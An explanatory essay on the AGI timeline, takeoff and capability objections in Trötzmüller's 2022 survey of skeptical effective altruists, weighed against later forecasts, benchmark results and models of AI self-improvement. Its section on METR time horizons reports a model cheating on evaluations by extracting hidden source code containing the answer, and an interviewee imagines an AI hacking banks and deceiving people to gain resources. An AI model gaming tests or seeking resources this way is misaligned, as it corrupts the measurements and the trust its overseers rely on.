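# Objections about AGI timelines and capability in Lukas Trötzmüller's 2022 survey of skeptical effective altruists

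## The survey and the three kinds of objection

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members, who call themselves EAs, give priority to AI safety, the work of preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. They worry mainly that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, might escape human control and cause human extinction. Other EAs find this scenario implausible, or accept some risk but think the movement gives it too much attention. In *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Lukas Trötzmüller (2022) reported what 22 of these skeptics had told him in interviews. He posted it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 18 July 2022.

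### The interviewees

To choose interviewees, Trötzmüller asked people whether the development of general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, excluding its deliberate use as a weapon, and whether AI safety was overrated as a cause within EA. People qualified if they answered no to the first question or yes to the second. The group therefore included people who took the danger seriously and whose only objection was that it received too much of the movement's effort. In a comment two days after publication, Trötzmüller wrote that many interviewees had accepted that AI could plausibly cause extinction.

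Trötzmüller found his interviewees through the effective altruism forum on Reddit, two Slack channels (one for EA groups, one for EAs in Germany) and the movement's Facebook group. In his invitation, he wrote that he wanted to talk to EAs who believed that AI safety "gets too much attention and is overblown".

Half of the 22 participants had spent between 10 and 50 hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety. Another 10% had spent less than 10 hours, 25% had spent 100 to 150 hours, and 15%, or about three people, had spent 150 hours or more. Most participants (55%) did not work with AI or machine learning, and for 20% it was a small part of their work. The remaining 25% worked in the field, including an AI developer, a data scientist and a doctoral student in computational neuroscience. While 30% of participants spent an hour a week or less on effective altruism, 15% spent more than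 20 hours.

Trötzmüller wanted to understand the interviewees' views rather than change them, though he raised counterarguments when they helped clarify a position. Most statements in the post are direct quotations, lightly edited. When someone spoke at length, he proposed a shorter version and asked for their approval. He left out general arguments about longtermism (the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in moral decisions) and warned that some statements might contain factual errors.

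### Limits of the survey

Trötzmüller did not count how many interviewees made each argument, so the post does not show how common any of them was. He cautioned that the number of bullet points under a heading does not indicate prevalence, since they may all come from one person. He had planned to publish how many interviewees agreed with each of his two screening questions. He explained in the comments that he dropped this plan because people discussing whether AI safety was overrated kept returning to whether the risk was real, and he could not separate the answers.

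A commenter, Vaidehi Agarwalla, asked whether the wording of the invitation might have skewed the sample. Trötzmüller replied that the sample was "biased in many ways". He mentioned where he had recruited, interviews that fell through because of time zones, and people who answered too late. He had also started recruiting on Reddit, then switched to Facebook. He wrote that he had aimed for a wide variety of arguments and that nobody should treat the interviewees as representative.

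Another commenter, Denise Melchin, thought the arguments were very mixed in strength and suggested that people with more exposure to the subject would have given better ones. A third asked which objections came only from people who had barely engaged with AI safety. Trötzmüller did not link the quotations to the figures on experience, so readers can't tell whether a weak argument came from a newcomer or from someone who works with AI every day.

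The interviews did not meaningfully change Trötzmüller's own view. He had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and already believed that AGI posed a substantial existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) this century. He found only a few of the arguments convincing. His reaction is weak evidence about the quality of the arguments, because he had a settled position beforehand and the interviews were not designed to test it.

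The date of the interviews matters for judging the objections now, because they took place before OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune (2026) credits that launch with defining ChatGPT's category. The interviewees had in mind GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, and DALL-E, its image generator. One argued that GPT-3's skill at imitating speech was no sign that superintelligence was near. Another wanted to hear what unexpected results people had obtained with the two systems. In November 2023 a reader named Kabir Kumar asked under the post how many of the 22 had since changed their minds, but nobody in the thread answered.

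### Timelines, takeoff and power

The post has 37 headings, on topics ranging from the speed of progress to whether the AI safety community resembles a cult. Twelve of them concern how soon AGI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, or how much it could do in the world. Timelines are estimates of when AGI, or another stated level of AI, will arrive. Takeoff, which can be fast or slow, is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Several interviewees thought a fast takeoff would require recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

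The grouping below is not Trötzmüller's, but the headings are.

| Objection | Headings in the post | What the objection disputes |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off | "Progress will be slow / Previous AI predictions have been wrong"; "AGI development is limited by a 'missing ingredient'"; "AGI development is limited by neuroscience"; "AGI development is limited by training"; "AI will not generalize to the real world"; "Long timelines mean we should invest less" | Short timelines |
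| Self-improvement and resources limit the speed | "Recursive self-improvement seems implausible"; "Constraints on Power Use and Resource Acquisition" | A fast takeoff |
| Intelligence gives limited power | "Great intelligence does not translate into great influence"; "Humans collaborating are stronger than one AGI"; "It is difficult to affect the physical world without a body"; "AGI would be under strict scrutiny, preventing bad outcomes" | The ability of a very capable AI to overpower humanity |

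Some statements fit more than one row. For instance, the interviewee under the heading on training argued that an AI could never get enough practice at deceiving real people, which is also a claim about how much power it could gain. The heading on scrutiny overlaps with the separate subject of human oversight, but the interviewee there also argued that taking over the world requires capital and time, no matter who attempts it.

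The objections are largely independent. Someone can expect AGI within ten years and still think that a shortage of chips and electricity will make the takeoff slow. The objections also affect different parts of the case for AI safety. Long timelines mostly weaken the claim that the work is urgent, and one interviewee who favored spending less said that a timeline of 20 years would justify a lot of effort. A slow takeoff would give people time to notice trouble and respond. If intelligence brings little power, AGI is less dangerous no matter when it arrives.

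Trötzmüller's post does not define AGI, and the interviewees moved between "AGI", "human level AI" and "superintelligence", although a person could expect one of these and doubt another. A commenter complained that general intelligence was an ill-posed concept. Companies and researchers use different definitions. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This bar is lower than one requiring nearly all intellectual work, in that "most" leaves a large remainder, but higher in that much economically valuable work is manual. Forecasters who expect the same technological progress may therefore name different years for AGI because they define it differently.

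### The interactive guide of 2023

In the 2022 post, Trötzmüller proposed a library of AI safety arguments modeled on Skeptical Science, a website that answers doubts about climate change. One commenter, Marshall, objected that the climate site rests on a scientific consensus and asked whether AI risk had anything similar. Eli Rose answered that it did not, and that it was unclear who the relevant experts would be.

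Trötzmüller later built something close to his proposal. He wrote an interactive guide with guidance and additional writing from Vael Gates, who had interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, and announced it on 1 February 2023. The guide became part of a website that also holds 83 of Gates's interview transcripts and a quantitative analysis of the answers, according to the announcement *“AI Risk Discussions” website*.

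According to *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023), the guide has five chapters, which cover when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem (AI systems do not always do what people want), the incentives an AI might have to seek resources and other means to its goals, the ways AI might be dangerous, and safety work. Each chapter opens with an argument, which the reader agrees or disagrees with. Readers who disagree pick an objection from a list and can open a short article with possible replies. They then mark whether the replies seem plausible and return to the start of the chapter. At the end, readers can compare their answers with the average visitor's.

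Most of the guide's objections and counterarguments came directly from Gates's interviews with AI researchers, so it is less of a reply to the 22 EAs than its origin suggests. The chapter on how AI might be dangerous, the natural place to discuss whether intelligence brings power, was a short interlude without counterarguments. Trötzmüller liked the look of the finished guide but thought parts of its argumentation could be more rigorous. He and Gates also wondered whether showing readers arguments against their stated opinions might make some of them more resistant.

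### What opponents disagree about

A collection of replies to objections is of little use if the two sides want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, to look for the source of the disagreement. Many prominent researchers and critics have discussed AI in long interviews on the podcast.

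They had language models summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and break it down into conclusions and premises. A premise could be a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models then compared each optimistic chain of reasoning with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, the models looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root if settling the other clashes would not resolve it.

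Of 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 82% turned out to contradict each other. For the pairs in which the models could locate a clash, the researchers compared each type's share of the root clashes with its share of all the premises the speakers had used:

| Type of premise | Share of root clashes | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
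| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Causal claims and forecasts together made up about two thirds of the roots of disagreement. The guests talked about facts more than anything else, but they clashed over them only half as often as that would predict. Clashes over values were also rarer than expected. One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether well-behaved AIs could contain rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures against new technology is relevant when there is no second chance.

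Koçak and colleagues also counted how many speakers relied on each line of argument, which Trötzmüller had not done. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Only two cited the time it takes to build computing infrastructure, and one cited bottlenecks that would prevent runaway self-improvement. Podcast guests differ from rank-and-file EAs, so these counts cannot stand in for the ones missing from the 2022 survey, but they do show that some well-known experts raise the same objections as Trötzmüller's interviewees.

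The method's reliance on language models is a weakness. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later sorting of clashes into types. The models also had to infer many values that speakers left unstated. Koçak and colleagues answer that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked through their differences for months, also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models. That project produced little convergence, so participants may keep their views even when evidence could in principle settle the dispute.

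The result is more useful to an onlooker, because forecasts can be checked as time passes and research can narrow disputes about causes. Most of the objections in Trötzmüller's post are forecasts or claims about causes. Some of the forecasts are too long to check directly. An interviewee who expected no AGI within 50 years, for example, cannot be proved right before 2072. But the interviewees usually supported such forecasts with claims that could be checked sooner, such as that AI had shown no sign of improving itself or could not make a reasonable prediction of its own. There are now more than four years of evidence on those claims.

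## The claim that AGI is far off

The interviewees who thought AGI was far off had several unrelated reasons, some of which have held up better than others. A few pointed to failed predictions. One said that people had been announcing AGI for a long time, while progress had been much slower than futurists claimed. Another said AGI might become possible in 70 or 80 years, but thought even that was unlikely. One interviewee was a translator, and forecasters had predicted for decades that machines would replace translators, well before they predicted the same for artists. The translator said machine translation had become quite good but still did a bad job in many places, and somebody had to fix the errors. The translator concluded only that the question of timing was hard.

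Another argument concerned the step from narrow systems to general ones. One interviewee said that AI safety advocates point to narrow systems that are already powerful, note that a general version is possible in theory, and assume that building it is not much harder. This person did not think the step was impossible, only harder than the advocates admitted.

The longest argument was that AGI needs a "missing ingredient". The interviewee who made it accepted that AGI would have to learn statistical relationships from data, as systems like GPT-3 do, but thought it would also need something that nobody had identified. The success of statistical learning was therefore no evidence that AGI was close. When Trötzmüller asked whether somebody might find the missing piece soon, the interviewee replied that human intelligence came out of a long evolution in an environment that people did not control,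 and that a slightly better algorithm, or the AI of 2022 inside a robot, would not reproduce it. On this view, worrying about AGI in 2022 was much like worrying about it when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The interviewee granted that this might look like moving the goalposts.

Others thought that progress toward AGI depends on progress in neuroscience. Researchers do not know how the brain produces intelligence, and one person in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* said that AGI will not come before we understand "what makes the brain work".

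Some of these arguments support weaker conclusions than the interviewees drew. If nobody knows what the missing ingredient is, we can't know how long it will take to find, so we should be very uncertain about the date rather than confident that it is late. The failed predictions show that people forecast AI badly, which should also lower our trust in forecasts of slow progress. The neuroscience argument is different because it is based on a specific step that has to come before AGI.

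### Biological anchors

The standard reply at the time was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to EA. Cotra wanted to know how much calculation the brain does. One can estimate this from the number of connections between neurons and how often they fire, without knowing how the brain thinks. Calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding two numbers. The total used to train or run an AI system is called its compute.

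Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined as software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using several biological quantities as guides. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute, given the trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending.

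The simplest anchor is the calculation that one brain does while a person grows up. Suppose the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

If AI learned as efficiently as people do, a training run of this size should produce something about as capable as an adult. At the other extreme, Cotra considered all the computation that nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most of the weight to anchors between these two.

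By April 2022, when Google announced its language model PaLM, a training run had exceeded the lifetime anchor. This was three months before Trötzmüller published his interviews. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training by multiplying a language model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of word fragments it reads, and the result by six. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion fragments, this gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the anchor. For PaLM, it gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Later runs used far more, and none of the early ones produced AGI.

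This rules out the most optimistic reading of the anchor, that matching a brain's lifetime of calculation would be enough with the methods of 2022. The result fits the missing-ingredient argument rather well, since the same amount of computation produces an adult in one case and a text generator in the other, and the difference must lie in how each learns. It does not weaken Cotra's forecast much, because she had given this anchor little weight. It also does not support the neuroscience objection, since AI models kept improving as developers added compute and refined their methods, without any comparable advance in understanding the brain.

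Cotra's method did not fully answer the missing-ingredient argument, though. The model estimates when enough compute will be affordable and largely assumes that researchers will have algorithms to use it with, which the interviewee doubted. Cotra acknowledged part of the problem. According to Hadshar, who compared several forecasts of the period, Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI within a few years, because data, testing or regulation could delay it after the compute became affordable. She expected the model to underestimate the chance in the distant future, since researchers might have found an entirely different route by then.

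In 2020 Cotra's median year for transformative AI was 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

### What forecasters expected

Other forecasters gave later dates, for milestones they defined in different ways. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 738 machine learning researchers, 17% of those contacted. Also in 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts of various kinds. The tournament's organizers now run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results.

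| Forecasters | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2059 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions across many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns a hard Atari game in 100 hours of play | 2060 |
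| Tournament AI experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | The same | 2046 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

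The last two rows are conditional. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median year if that happened was 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%).

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the question is worded. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI existed, and about a 21% chance by 2050. The organizers later asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median answer was 13%, and the experts' was 25%. The interviewee who expected no AGI within 50 years therefore held a view similar to that of many forecasters in the tournament. Several teams also made the same arguments as Trötzmüller's interviewees, such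 as the 75-year record of overoptimistic predictions and the need to understand human mental processes better.

Researchers' answers to AI Impacts' survey put the 50% point at 2061 in 2016. Six years later, after advances that included GPT-3, their estimate was only two years earlier, at 2059.

### What happened instead

The tournament's organizers later checked its short-range forecasts. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had estimated 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

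Benjamin Todd scored a larger set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the hype. He later joined the LEAP panel, where he predicted faster progress than most but still underestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
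|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
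| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was too optimistic, and they were only slightly so.

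Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Over 1,000 AI researchers answered a later round of AI Impacts' survey in December 2024. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 AI appears to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came less than two years into an expected wait of 30. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something like it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

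These results weaken both the argument that progress has been too slow to take AGI seriously and one interviewee's claim that nothing relevant has changed since Deep Blue. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas systems that grew out of statistical learning now write programs and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. An ingredient may still be missing, but original mathematics evidently doesn't require it.

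Todd's list is somewhat selective, because he mostly scored questions that he had chosen to write about or that LEAP had asked. Several concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of attempts. The people who expected little change in the economy as a whole have been right so far.

### Time horizons

The most cited measure of progress that falls between test scores and economic effects comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, and the AI usually works several times faster. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt most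 of the tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human times and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a time horizon of about half a minute. GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year.

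A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that AI can do every two-day job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The human times are for a capable newcomer, who takes longer than a colleague familiar with the project. AI did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The horizon is also shorter when AI has to succeed more reliably. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes.

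By 2026 the measure was also nearing its upper limit. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, and METR (2026) had already noted in January that its revised set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. Some models also cheat, which makes their results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how the evaluators counted such attempts.

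In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential growth continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models did less well on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR employees considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

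### The skeptics' case in 2026

A careful skeptic can therefore concede the mathematics and still expect AGI to take a long time. The most thorough version of this case predates the results of 2026. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, first published in 2025 as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data. Its main example is AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's AI for the strategy game StarCraft II, which began by imitating human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. The essay assumes, very generously, that a professional player has played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. That is about 23 years of nonstop play, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

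The essay argues that more training cannot close such a gap because the data for most skills does not exist. For instance, few recordings of psychotherapy sessions are available, and almost none of closed-door negotiations. Skills also have to adapt when circumstances change. Some top players who faced AlphaStar repeatedly think they learned to beat it, while AlphaStar did not learn from them. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand.

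This version of the missing-ingredient argument is better because it names the ingredient, and one can measure how much data a system needs. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because a human player starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while AlphaStar started with almost nothing. The essay also said that language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that even a millionfold increase in data and compute would produce one. Within a year, the proofs of 2026 provided such ideas. They undermine the essay's view that models can do little beyond what their training data covers, and with it the extreme confidence of the forecast. Its point about scarce data holds up better, because in mathematics AI can generate its own practice material and check the results.

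Evidence from real work is consistent with this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Six models at one organization are a small sample, but these tasks are closer than a programming test to what most definitions of AGI require.

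Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison using figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. Others had estimated METR-style horizons from recent models' test scores. At an 80% success rate, those estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. This gap is similar to the experience of the translator who kept finding errors in machine output.

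How far off AGI seems now depends heavily on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He noted that this leaves out most actual jobs. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could fail it because it can't do a few of them. So the panel's late median is compatible with very capable AI arriving much earlier. The panelists also answered before the summer's results in mathematics, and one of their forecasts had already proved slow. They predicted an 80% time horizon of about three and a half hours for the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview came close to that before the survey closed.

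The pace of AI progress could also change if AI does more of the research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic. This is relevant to the objections to recursive self-improvement.

### Whether long timelines justify spending less

Some interviewees drew a practical conclusion from their long timelines. One complained that AI safety advocates assume AGI will come in 30 to 60 years, but insist that their arguments hold for any date when someone replies that this leaves time to fix the problems. This interviewee thought large investments made sense if AGI was 50 or 60 years away. If it was further off, EAs should still work on it, but less than on the risks from nuclear war and bioweapons.

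By that standard, the forecasts published by 2022 justified a lot of spending, since the surveys' medians were 24 to 38 years away. The dispute was about the forecasts rather than their implications. Cotra's median of 2040 fell even within the 20-year threshold that one interviewee named, though the surveys' medians did not.

The inference is partly sound, because researchers in 2022 could not study systems that did not exist yet, and money saved then could pay for better-informed work later or help prevent a nuclear war in the meantime. But training researchers and building up a body of results take decades, no matter how much money is available at the end. A median estimate also doesn't show how likely AGI is to arrive early. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years and believes that today's safety work will be useless if it arrives later. The work is then worth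 a fifth as much as it would be if AGI were certain to arrive in that time. Whether that is enough to justify funding it also depends on how bad the outcome would be, how much the work would help, and how much money the problem already attracts compared with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

The experts on LEAP's panel put an 80% chance on AGI arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance on it arriving by 2039. Together, these estimates imply about a one in five chance of AGI within 13 years, even though the panel's median year is 2050.

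## The claim that self-improvement and resources will limit the speed

The interviewees who rejected a fast takeoff had doubts about AI improving its own software, and about the money and hardware it would need.

Two interviewees in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* found recursive self-improvement hard to believe. One said that developers train an AI to get better at one thing and it does, but it never starts improving itself at other things on its own. The other could not think of any training data that would teach an AI to benefit from changing its own code, or any reason to give it access to that code. This interviewee also expected the process to run too slowly for a fast takeoff. When Trötzmüller asked about a simulated brain that improved itself inside a computer, the interviewee doubted that a digital person could do this easily even in 1,000 years, because nobody knows enough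 about the brain.

The objections about resources were more varied. One interviewee imagined an AI that had to find its own money and might try to hack banks, but getting past their fraud controls would mean deceiving people by phone or hiring an actor. Mastering the stock market would take years, and somebody would notice and switch the AI off. Others said that transistors were barely shrinking and that quantum tunneling, in which electrons leak through very thin barriers, would eventually make further progress very difficult. AGI might be possible on a supercomputer that used megawatts of power, but it would be too inefficient to scale up, and the supercomputer's owners would have better uses for it. The AGI would also have to wait for factories to make more chips.

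### The feedback argument

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast takeoff. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

An AI can improve itself without rewriting its own program if it can do an AI researcher's job, which is to write code and run experiments to train a better successor. Developers have a commercial reason to train AI for this work, since customers pay for programming and research. That largely answers the interviewee who could not see where the training would come from.

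Good's argument leaves open whether progress would speed up, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the research organization Forethought, has built several models that weigh these effects against each other. In a simple version, S is software efficiency, or how much AI developers can get out of a given amount of compute, and R is research effort. The proportional growth rate of S is

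growth rate = constant × R^λ · S^(−β).

A higher λ means extra research effort speeds up progress more. A higher β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as the software gets better.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose AI takes over all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it increases over time only if λ is greater than β.

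Take β = 1. At λ = 1.2, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. At λ = 0.7, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, and the next one takes about 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these times:

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
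| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |

A modest difference in λ therefore separates a fast takeoff from a slow one. Either way, the acceleration could not last forever, because the performance software can get from a chip must have some limit.

### Diminishing returns

Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), put the ratio of λ to β at around 1.2 but allowed for anything from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that covers all three columns of the table. They gave a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

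Such estimates rest on little data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated the ratio for several kinds of software and found it below one for the chess engine Stockfish and above one for computer vision, with wide margins of error. S is also hard to measure. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some dubious statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms.

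The philosopher David Thorstad is a prominent critic of the feedback argument. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, so the claim of sustained acceleration needs far stronger evidence than its defenders have offered. For example, he points out that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the historical pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

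This example supports Thorstad less than it seems to. Transistor counts doubled about 20 times over that period, while an 18-fold increase in research is a little over four doublings. For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as S^β, so the ratio of λ to β was about 20 ÷ 4.2, or nearly 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to prevent an explosion if the chips had been doing the research. The ratio is probably too high, because the calculation attributes all the gains to researchers when much more expensive equipment also contributed. The example still shows that diminishing returns alone are not enough for Thorstad's conclusion.

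Thorstad also argues that large gains in computing have often brought much smaller gains in what computers can do. For example, a chess program needs many times more computation for each equal step up in playing strength. The growth model does not account for this because S measures efficiency. A thousandfold gain in efficiency does not necessarily make an AI a thousand times better at anything people care about.

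### Whether research can do without more compute

The model above has another weakness. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Even if AI supplied unlimited researchers, they might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If R combines labor and compute this way and λ is still 1.2, then with a fixed stock of chips, R rises only as S^0.55, and the effective λ falls to 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66. This is below β, so progress slows down instead of exploding.

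In Greenblatt's formula, enough extra labor can still make up for any shortage of compute, which may be too optimistic. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below one, the scarcer input eventually caps progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their analysis it was about 2.6, so labor could replace compute quite easily. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the same data gave an elasticity close to zero, so a shortage of compute would eventually cap progress.

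Some ideas need large experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. In 2019, its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. Its benefits became clear only as models grew. But automated researchers might choose experiments better than people do, or find more ways to learn from small ones.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

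In 2022 the interviewees were right that nobody had seen AI take over its own improvement, but the evidence has since changed. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that in September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate.

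Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if each line of code was as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. The team's main public measure was an internal version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

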